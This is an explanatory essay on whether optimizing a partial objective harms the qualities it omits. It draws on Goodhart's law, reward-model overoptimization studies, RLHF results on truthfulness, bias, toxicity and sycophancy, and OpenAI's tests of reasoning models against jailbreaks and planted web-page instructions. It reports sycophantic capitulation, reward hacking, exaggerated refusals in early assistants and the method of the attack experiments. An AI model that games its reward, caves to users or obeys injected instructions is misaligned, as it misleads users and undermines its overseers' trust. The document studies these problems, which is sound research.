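# When optimizing a partial objective leaves omitted qualities intact or improves them

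## The degradation thesis and what would count against it

A partial objective, or proxy, is a measure that people optimize although it covers only part of what they want. For example, a school may want its pupils to understand mathematics and to learn some music and history, but parents and inspectors see only the mathematics score. An omitted quality is anything people care about that the proxy does not measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also uses exams as an example. Students who know a subject usually do better in its exams, but a strong enough incentive to score well also makes cheating attractive, which can raise scores without adding understanding.

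The degradation thesis is the claim that optimizing a partial objective tends to worsen the qualities it omits. People usually defend it with an argument from either monetary economics or artificial intelligence.

### Goodhart's law and Russell's argument

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the definitions the banks had chosen as targets. That year the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted and that is apparently Goodhart's own, describes the remark as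 a throwaway line based on limited observation. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Both wordings are about the measure. An exam score can stop being a good guide to understanding while understanding stays the same or improves more slowly than the score. The degradation thesis also requires understanding itself to get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish these cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Past some point, pushing the measure further may be merely useless for the true goal or may harm it, and in their model the outcome depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are.

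The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a more direct argument, about artificial intelligence, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

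Suppose, for example, that a school week has thirty hours and only the mathematics score counts. Moving an hour from music to mathematics raises the score a little, and losing the music hour doesn't lower it. The same is true of every further hour, so the timetable with the highest score has no music, even if the last few hours of mathematics add almost nothing.

The example works because music and mathematics compete for the same thirty hours. If more reading practice helped pupils with word problems, the same single-minded school would teach more reading, and an omitted quality would rise. Whether an omitted quality is pushed to a good or bad extreme therefore depends on how it is causally connected to the measure. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raises a different doubt. It considers Russell's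 claim likely when maximizing a variable pushes it to values that would not otherwise occur, but less clear when the variables only have to reach plausible values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) does prove a version of the claim, for a world with limited resources and under stated conditions.

Russell's sentence contains "often" and "may", but people who repeat it tend to drop both words. His later position extends the argument to more cases without making it more certain. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) sees very little chance that anyone can specify objectives completely and correctly once AI systems leave artificial settings such as board games. If he is right, nearly every objective in practical use is partial.

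### Three forms of the thesis

People who say that omitted qualities get worse may mean any of three things, and the evidence that would count against them differs.

The strong form of the degradation thesis holds that omitted qualities always fall. A single well-measured exception is enough to refute it, and few researchers would defend it. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a paper about catastrophic risk, states that the known mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful.

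The degradation thesis usually holds that optimizing a partial objective tends to make the omitted qualities worse. This is a claim about a rate, so testing it requires a fair sample of partial objectives. Cases chosen because the omitted quality held up cannot be used to estimate that rate, and neither can the much larger stock of anecdotes collected because something went wrong.

Karwowski and colleagues come closest to counting how often degradation occurs, though only in simulation. They generated many small artificial worlds, such as grids that a software agent crosses one square at a time. For each world they drew a true reward and a second, random reward, then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies ranging from nearly faithful to nearly unrelated. They optimized each proxy at 27 levels of pressure and measured the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases the true reward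 rose and then dropped. They call the effect "common (albeit not universal)", which seems fair, but the figure depends on how they built the proxies and does not transfer to schools or social media. It also covers only the true reward as a whole. A school can improve overall while its music teaching gets worse, so even in the cases without this drop, some qualities the proxy omitted could have declined.

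The limiting form of the thesis holds that omitted qualities fall once optimization is strong enough. Optimization is stronger when a system pushes harder toward high scores on the measure, for example by training for longer or choosing from more candidates. Testing this form requires a series of measurements at increasing strength, because qualities that hold up at one level could still fall at a higher one.

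Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why mild optimization can be misleading. Drawing on earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, they list four mechanisms, which they expect to appear at roughly increasing levels of strength:

- *Regressional*: the measure contains noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for luck. A basketball team chosen on height alone will be worse than the general link between height and skill would suggest.
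- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- *Extremal*: optimization reaches unusual situations in which the old correlation no longer holds.
- *Adversarial*: other agents manipulate the measure.

The noise mechanism alone typically makes true quality improve less than the score, but doesn't reduce it. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, then on average half of any gain in the score is real, however hard one selects. For quality to decline, one of the other mechanisms must be present, or the noise must be less well-behaved. Demski and Garrabrant find the extremal mechanism especially worrying because weak optimization may give no sign of it.

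The limiting form may become impossible to test, since its defenders can answer any good result by saying the optimization was not yet strong enough. It becomes a useful claim when someone predicts roughly where the decline should begin. Language models are one of the few areas where researchers have tried to do that.

### How language models get their objectives

A language model writes text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then often on examples of good answers written by people. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

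In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes an answer and outputs a number predicting how well people would like it. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This objective is partial because the people comparing answers cannot check everything they care about, and the reward model reproduces their judgment imperfectly. Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further, by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-*n* sampling.

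Because a reward model learned from particular kinds of answers, its scores become less reliable as the language model moves away from them. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If there are two possible answers, and training moves their probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10, it is about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Training then maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it began.

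Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this distance to trace what happens as optimization gets stronger. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized language models against those smaller ones, and looked up the gold score at each stage. It rose at first and later fell. For best-of-*n* sampling the curve fits

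$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidate answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

This is good evidence for a version of the limiting form, although the gold score measures general preference and doesn't show whether a particular quality, such as truthfulness, rose or fell. More comparison data gave better gold scores and a smaller decline. In their setup, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL distance and acted much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),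 reports similar declines in methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model.

Verifiable-reward training replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests. Developers rely on it heavily for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The check is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences, but it is, if anything, a more partial objective. A correct final answer earns the reward whether or not the model is polite, admits uncertainty elsewhere, or refuses dangerous requests.

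Staying close to the starting model does not guarantee safety in either kind of training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model with reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward improved from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. Eighty-four questions is a small sample, but in a separate comparison on 320 questions, the trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than the starting model's, and its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal phrasing.

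### Improvements, declines and null results

Optimizing a partial objective has a benign spillover when it causes an omitted quality to improve. If a school's music improves in the year it starts chasing mathematics scores, but only because a gifted music teacher happened to arrive, the improvement is not a benign spillover.

Many studies find neither improvement nor decline. A null result means that a study found no statistically detectable effect, but a real one may still exist. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, shows how large it could be. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of an outcome across people. On a well-being questionnaire with an SD of 10 points, a fall of 0.30 SD is 3 points, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to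 about the 38th percentile.

Two hypothetical trials of a change to a social media feed both estimate that it lowered well-being by 0.02 SD. Neither can distinguish this from zero, so both could be reported as "no effect found". The small trial has about 100 people in each group and a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.26 SD. The large one has about 4,800 in each group and an interval from −0.06 to +0.02 SD. Suppose researchers had agreed beforehand that a fall of 0.10 SD would be worth worrying about. The large trial rules out a fall of that size with 95% confidence. The small trial is compatible with a fall three times as big and also with a sizeable improvement, so it provides very little evidence either way.

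The opposite mistake is also possible. A very large trial might find a fall of 0.03 SD with an interval from −0.05 to −0.01. A supporter of the strong form could fairly cite this statistically detectable decline, but it is much smaller than the decline the researchers had agreed would be concerning.

### Four checks for each case

Whether a particular case counts against the degradation thesis depends on four questions.

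1. Was the quality really omitted? People comparing two answers may prefer the true one when they can tell which it is, and in that case the reward model already counts truthfulness to some degree. A gain in truthfulness is then partly the objective doing its job. Omission is often a matter of degree, and the instructions given to the people judging are a good place to look.

2. Did anyone measure it independently of the objective? A rising exam score cannot show that understanding rose if the exam is what the school was chasing. A different test, with nothing riding on it and with outsiders marking it, can.

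3. What was the comparison? A school before and after a new policy differs in everything else that changed that year, which is why random assignment is so valuable. For a language model, the cleanest comparison is the same model before and after the training in question. Comparing a new product with its predecessor mixes in new data, a different size, and often safety training aimed directly at the quality under study.

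4. How strong was the optimization? For a school or hospital this means the size of the bonus or penalty and how many years it lasted. For a language model it may mean training steps, number of candidates or KL divergence, but these do not convert neatly into one another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling does for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advise against using it to compare methods. A quality that held steady under a small bonus for two years is evidence against the strong form of the thesis. It says little about what a large bonus would do over ten.

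## Early assistant models trained on human preferences: truthfulness, toxicity and bias

In March 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, an early family of assistant models trained on human preferences. OpenAI measured several qualities besides preference and recorded what it had told the human judges, so all four checks apply at least in part.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. GPT-3 often failed to do what a request asked. When they asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of more story prompts.

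### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, after a screening test. Most of the prompts (the requests given to the model) came from customers trying out earlier versions, and over 96% were in English. Training had three steps.

1. Labelers wrote good answers and the model learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
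2. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. OpenAI optimized the model from step one against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty.

Ouyang and colleagues trained models this way with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training met its objective of producing outputs that people prefer. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and even the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3.

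### Results on truthfulness, toxicity and bias

In a closed task, such as summarizing an article, the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Labelers found made-up content in 41% of GPT-3's answers to such tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's. This is the clearest truthfulness gain in the study, but summarization, extraction and closed question answering accounted for only about 9% of customers' prompts. The 21% figure is for the model that had gone through all three training steps. Ouyang and colleagues' chart of these results shows that the model from step one, which had only imitated labelers, made things up less often than the finished InstructGPT. Optimizing the reward model therefore seems to have reversed part of the improvement from imitation.

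The second truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An automatic scorer rated 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 27% after step one and 69% for InstructGPT. Human raters found a much smaller change, which Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant". At 1.3 billion parameters, the automatic score rose from 19% to 29%, but human raters found InstructGPT slightly worse than GPT-3.

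According to the March 2022 summary of the results, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often" in the conference version later that year, and they thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains. The human ratings are more reliable, and they support a modest improvement in the two larger models.

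To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models sentence openings, some of them offensive, and scored how rude or hateful the continuations were. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was considerably worse than GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, its average toxicity score was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Training had made the model better at following instructions, so its toxicity rose or fell depending on what the prompt requested. Ouyang and colleagues consider this tendency to follow even harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

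Ouyang and colleagues found no improvement on bias. Their tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and an unbiased model should assign both the same probability. InstructGPT's scores were almost identical to GPT-3's, and they got worse when the prompt asked the model to be respectful. The worse scores are hard to interpret because a model that becomes more certain in general will also favour one sentence of each pair more strongly, whether or not that sentence is the stereotyped one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened.

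### Whether the labels already counted truthfulness

InstructGPT's training objective only partly omitted truthfulness. When labelers produced the training data, OpenAI had them prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more, so the researchers knew that the training objective differed from what they wanted. But the training labelers were still instructed to consider whether answers were truthful, and on closed tasks they could check answers against the source text. The drop in made-up information on these tasks is therefore mostly not a spillover from optimizing other qualities.

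Labelers also had instructions to reward epistemic humility, or admitting what one does not know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model overlearned this. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. But truthfulness did not improve by itself where the training data gave little guidance. Few training prompts contained a false premise, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise.

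The evaluation was also not fully independent, because the ratings of made-up content came from the same team of contractors whose preferences had trained the reward model. A separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as strongly, but that result does not check the ratings of made-up content.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues describe training assistants at the AI company Anthropic in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They state that honesty was not an explicit focus. Reinforcement learning still improved the large models' TruthfulQA scores, and the improvement grew with model size.

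The training objective included honesty, so this gain was not a benign spillover. Crowdworkers talked with the model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and had to pick the "more helpful and honest" one. The researchers, who had also told them that "lying isn't helpful", presume that this explains the gain. But the objective covered honesty only as far as crowdworkers could detect dishonesty, and they were not expected to do much fact-checking. They often preferred replies with web links that did not work, though they could have checked the links by clicking them.

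The reward model had the same weakness. In all of its most confident mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored a fluent but subtly wrong reply above one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, the wrong reply was a polished explanation of US presidential elections that misstated the number of electors. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply, and it may have been unlike anything in the reward model's training data. But optimization tends to move a model toward unfamiliar replies that score well, so the example suggests how truthfulness could fall with further optimization.

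### Harmlessness as a quality that helpfulness training opposed

Bai and colleagues collected their data on harmlessness separately from their data on helpfulness, which makes harmlessness a much clearer example of an omitted quality. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of two replies. The researchers could then train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons alone and test whether it could identify the less harmful of two replies.

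A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful of two replies, which means it systematically scored the harmful reply higher. This is fairly intuitive, since the reply that best helps someone plan a robbery is also the most harmful one. A reward model trained only on harmlessness did correspondingly badly on helpfulness. Training on a mixture of both largely solved the problem. Larger reward models reached higher accuracy on both qualities at once and depended less on the exact proportions of the mixture.

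The assistants showed the same pattern as their reward models. Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the same group's follow-up, also describes the assistant trained for both as significantly more harmless. Because these comparisons are with assistants that were also trained for harmlessness, they do not show whether helpfulness training made the starting model worse, or by how much. The reward model's below-chance score is more informative on this point because it shows which way the objective was pushing.

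Training for harmlessness also caused problems. Earlier in the project, many of the assistants answered anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated caution, such as by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. An assistant can easily score well on harmlessness by refusing, and the researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and had not optimized helpfulness enough.

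### Skills that the labelers did not judge

The human feedback did omit some qualities, and the two projects got different results on them. OpenAI's models scored lower on several standard tests of language skill. With reinforcement learning on the reward model alone, the largest model's score fell from 64 to 44 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and from 39 to 24 on translating French into English. On DROP, which tests reasoning over numbers in a passage, its score fell from 28 to 13, although most of that loss had already happened in step one.

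Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into step three, and they called this version InstructGPT. It scored 60 on SQuAD and 34 on translation, but only 15 on DROP. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, it did slightly better than GPT-3. In experiments with the smallest model, even raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual size did not restore the lost scores, and it substantially reduced the reward. In this case, the protection came from adding the neglected skills back into the objective in a rough form.

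At Anthropic, the effect of reinforcement learning depended on model size. Small models declined sharply on a range of language tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and held steady when given some. The feedback contained hardly any code, because the crowdworkers had no instructions to test programming and most of them probably could not program. Bai and colleagues nevertheless found that their usual training made large code-writing models somewhat better at writing short Python functions, and small ones worse.

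Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to a general improvement in following instructions, which is a plausible way for one kind of training to help another. The gain shouldn't be overstated, though, because a base code model with a well-chosen prompt did slightly better than the trained one. Training may have drawn out an ability that was already there. They also warn that conclusions from small models may be wrong for large ones. Comparing sizes is complicated because 52-billion-parameter models had written nearly all of the replies that people compared, so the feedback suited the large models best.

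### Smaller models trained on Anthropic's data

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, got much less favourable results. They trained four openly available models, with between 1.4 and about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 100,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons. The models first learned to imitate the preferred replies, then underwent either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Li and colleagues tested five qualities before training, after imitation and at the end.

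| Quality | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognizing 983 wrong actions as wrong | Misses fell from 57% to about 39% |
| Toxicity | Continuing offensive sentence openings | No clear net change |
| Bias | Agreeing with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement rose by 150% |
| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Accuracy fell by 25% |
| Privacy | Withholding personal details on request | Leaks rose by 12% |

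The last three changes are relative, so a 25% fall in accuracy could mean a drop from 40% to 30%.

Li and colleagues found that the models improved on ethics and got worse on bias, but both changes could have happened simply because the models became readier to say "yes". Both tests asked the model to choose between "yes" and "no". Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so "yes, this is wrong" was always the correct answer. In the bias test, "yes, I agree" was always the biased answer. Li and colleagues do suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they apply this only to bias. Including some actions that weren't wrong in the ethics test would have shown whether the models had learned anything about ethics.

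The fall in truthfulness is the most direct conflict with the earlier work, and model size may explain part of it. Bai and colleagues saw truthfulness gains only in large models, and InstructGPT's only failure on TruthfulQA was at 1.3 billion parameters. But size cannot fully explain the conflict, because InstructGPT improved at 6 billion parameters while Li and colleagues' models of about 7 billion got worse. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research did not find larger models inherently more trustworthy, but that is a weak reason to set aside a trend that Bai and colleagues measured directly.

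The way the researchers used the data probably matters more. Li and colleagues used the same kind of comparisons that had produced truthfulness gains at Anthropic, but they first trained the models to imitate the preferred replies, which Anthropic did not do. Most of the damage to truthfulness and bias came at that step. A preferred reply is only the better of two machine-written ones and can still be false or offensive. In this data, 5.7% of the preferred replies were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model that imitates preferred replies learns their faults along with their merits, instead of learning how they differ from the rejected ones, as it would from comparisons. Li and colleagues give this explanation for toxicity, which rose slightly after imitation and then fell again. The same explanation may well apply to truthfulness, though they did not test that. InstructGPT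 also began with imitation, but its labelers had written the answers themselves.

Differences in test format could also explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI had people rate short written answers, whereas Li and colleagues showed the model four or five options and asked it to repeat the correct one. In one of their published examples, the model's reply combines the number of one option with the wording of another, and it is not obvious how to mark that.

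Most of the increase in privacy leaks, by contrast, came from the preference stage. In this test, the model received information such as someone's phone number, with an instruction to keep it private, and then a user asked for it. As with harmlessness, the omitted quality required the model to refuse, but the objective mostly rewarded it for complying.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, and researchers have disagreed about whether preference training creates it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the dispute arose because the word covers two behaviours with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (versions of models saved at successive stages of training) from five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

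In their first experiment, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" appeared before a multiple-choice question. A model might change its answer because the sentence influenced it strongly or because it had barely preferred its original answer, and Yao and colleagues separated the two. They define the gap as the logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer minus the logarithm of the probability of the suggested one. The push is the amount by which a suggestion $s$ shrinks that gap:

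$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s),$$

where $\text{gap}_0$ is the gap without any suggestion. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as $\text{gap}_0$.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's suggested answer 20%, a difference of about 1.1 in log probability. If the user's opinion shifts that difference by 1.5 toward the suggested answer, the model changes its answer. If training raises the first probability to 95% and lowers the second to 1%, the difference becomes about 4.6, and the same shift no longer changes the answer. Someone who only counted changed answers would conclude that training had made the model less sycophantic, although the user's opinion influences it as much as before.

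In the real models, training after the base stage (when a model has learned only to predict text) multiplied the lead of the model's favoured answer by between two and twenty, while accuracy on most of the tests moved by only a few points. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training mostly preserved such rankings. The direction stayed the same in 196 of 200 cases (ten comparisons on four sets of questions, for five pairs of base and released models). But in three of the model families, later training made the differences between sources several times larger.

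The second behaviour appears when a user objects after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues tested this with the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and no alternative. The base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even after accounting for how firmly the answers were held. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. When the user named a wrong alternative, several models gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones.

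Preference training did not always cause this tendency. In Tülu 3, an open model family with published training stages, the tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, another open family, it grew at every stage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the direction of the change depends on how agreement and reward vary together in the starting model, so mixed results are expected. Yao and colleagues measured only the first letter of multiple-choice answers in two-turn exchanges and did not study models that reason before answering.

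Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a clearer effect in OLMo 3, where the preference stage more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement. Much of the data for that stage consisted of 125,000 pairs assembled without judging individual replies. The preferred reply came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy even when nobody designed the objective to reward agreement.

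### Other measurements from 2026

If a model becomes firmer without becoming more accurate, its remaining errors should also become more confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports such an increase. When Tülu 3's answers were limited to about three words or word fragments, confident errors rose from 0.28% of answers in the base model to 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning. They remained rare, but in other model families preference training and verifiable-reward training multiplied them further, by up to 13.7 times.

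In contrast to InstructGPT's results on closed tasks, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds that models' silent departures from the task they were given increase during training. In a controlled run without safety data, supervised fine-tuning added 8.7 percentage points to the faithfulness gap and DPO added another 11.5. The reward model scored unfaithful replies higher on factual content, so the problem came at least partly from the preferences, not only from the method of optimizing them. Later training with verifiable rewards did not remove the gap in any of the model families.

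Training can also worsen toxicity and bias. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) examines small models after reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning, for example correct answers in the right format. On harmless prompts, their toxicity was 20.9%, compared with 13.5% for an ordinary instruction-trained model, and stereotyping increased more than it did after supervised training on reasoning examples. The reward did not include human preferences, so labelers' preference for agreeable replies cannot explain these results.

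## Reasoning models: resistance to misuse and manipulation

Verifiable rewards do not measure whether a reasoning model would help someone commit fraud or obey a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, so resistance to misuse and manipulation seems to be an omitted quality. Unlike the findings of *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, results OpenAI published in January 2025 were encouraging. Its reasoning models became harder to attack when they thought for longer.

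The improvement has at least three possible causes. Training on hard problems may make a model better at working out what its rules require. Longer thinking may help a model apply rules it already knows, with no change to the model itself. Or the developer may have trained the model to resist attacks, in which case the improvement is not a side effect of optimizing for something else. The effects of reasoning ability and thinking time are hard to separate, because reasoning training is what makes long thinking useful. The effect of safety training is easier to isolate in principle, but developers rarely release a model without it.

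### OpenAI's experiments with thinking time

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, by requesting more or less reasoning effort. Requesting more effort also improves the models' ordinary performance. The researchers did not train the models on examples of attacks, a method called adversarial training, for the tasks they studied. Except in the image tests, they also did not prompt the models to watch for attacks.

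In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt. The attacker controlled that passage and wanted the model to answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. These goals are artificial, but nobody can dispute whether an attack succeeded. Other tasks were closer to real use:

- answering a factual question from a web page that contained planted instructions
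- following one unambiguous rule from OpenAI's specification for its models
- classifying images that someone had altered to mislead
- refusing requests for harmful information

On the mathematics tasks, stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed attack strength, the success rate tended toward zero as thinking time grew. The planted web instructions also stopped working in most settings once the model thought for long enough. In one published chain of reasoning, the model considers the planted answer of 42, identifies it as part of the passage it should ignore, and does the multiplication.

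Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known attack methods and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. That score improved almost steadily with thinking time. They also had forty human testers attack o1-preview set to five levels of effort, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three middle levels were nearly the same, at 15.6 to 16.8.

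The researchers then tried each level's 20 successful attacks on the other levels. These attacks worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Those two levels faced 60 of the same attacks, but each also faced the 20 found against the other. The attacks found against the highest level may have been better, which could explain part of the gap.

### Where longer thinking did not help

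A small amount of thinking sometimes helped the attacker. Some attacks tried to make the model answer with the correct result plus one, which requires being able to solve the problem. As the model thought more, these attacks succeeded more often at first, then less often.

Ambiguous rules were a more serious exception. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but cannot fix a law's loopholes. An automated attacker that could rephrase harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between OpenAI's policies and the automatic grader. Once the attacker had removed the obvious bad intent, answering often no longer broke the policy, but the grader still counted the answer as harmful. This explanation is plausible, since much of the information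 has legitimate uses, though a person with bad intentions might still get something useful from the answer.

Requesting more effort helps on average, but a model may not use the extra thinking time, or may use it badly. Zaremba and colleagues found attacks that made the models, especially o1-mini, think less than usual. They also looked at the 5% of cases in which a model had thought longest for the effort requested. At all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often in those cases than in typical ones, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

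Because the researchers compared each model with itself, they can credit most of the improvement to thinking time. They did not compare o1 with the same model before reasoning training, so they can't tell whether that training made it more resistant. They also list several things that someone must give a model before extra thinking can help, including knowledge of the rules and the ability to tell instructions from untrusted text.

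A related worry is "safetywashing", the practice of presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. Zaremba and colleagues reply that on similar tests, models with more computation in their initial training had been less robust, so general capability does not automatically make models more robust. The worry matters less for the degradation thesis, because if a general gain in capability does make a model harder to misuse, that is a benign spillover.

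### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI included safety in its reasoning models' training. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a four-step process that taught the o-series models the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering.

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It showed a model the relevant rules along with a request, collected reasoning that referred to the rules, and used a reward model that could see the policies to filter out poor examples.
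3. It removed the rules from the prompts and trained the helpful model to imitate the examples, so that the model would learn to recall the rules unaided.
4. It applied reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

A reward model that is given the safety policies and scores answers against them makes safety part of the objective. When o1 thinks for longer about a harmful request, it uses a skill that OpenAI deliberately trained. This weakens the claim that safety was an omitted quality, especially for harmful requests, where Zaremba and colleagues relied on what the models had learned about policy during safety training. The claim is stronger for the mathematics tasks, where the prompt stated the rule. Even there, the general tendency to check a request against a rule may have come from safety training.

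OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. A model could not achieve both just by refusing more often. But the other three models differ from o1 in much more than reasoning, so the model from step one, which had reasoning training but no safety data, would be a far better comparison.

Training a model to reason about rules does not remove all of its earlier tendencies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model.

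### Verifiable rewards and refusals

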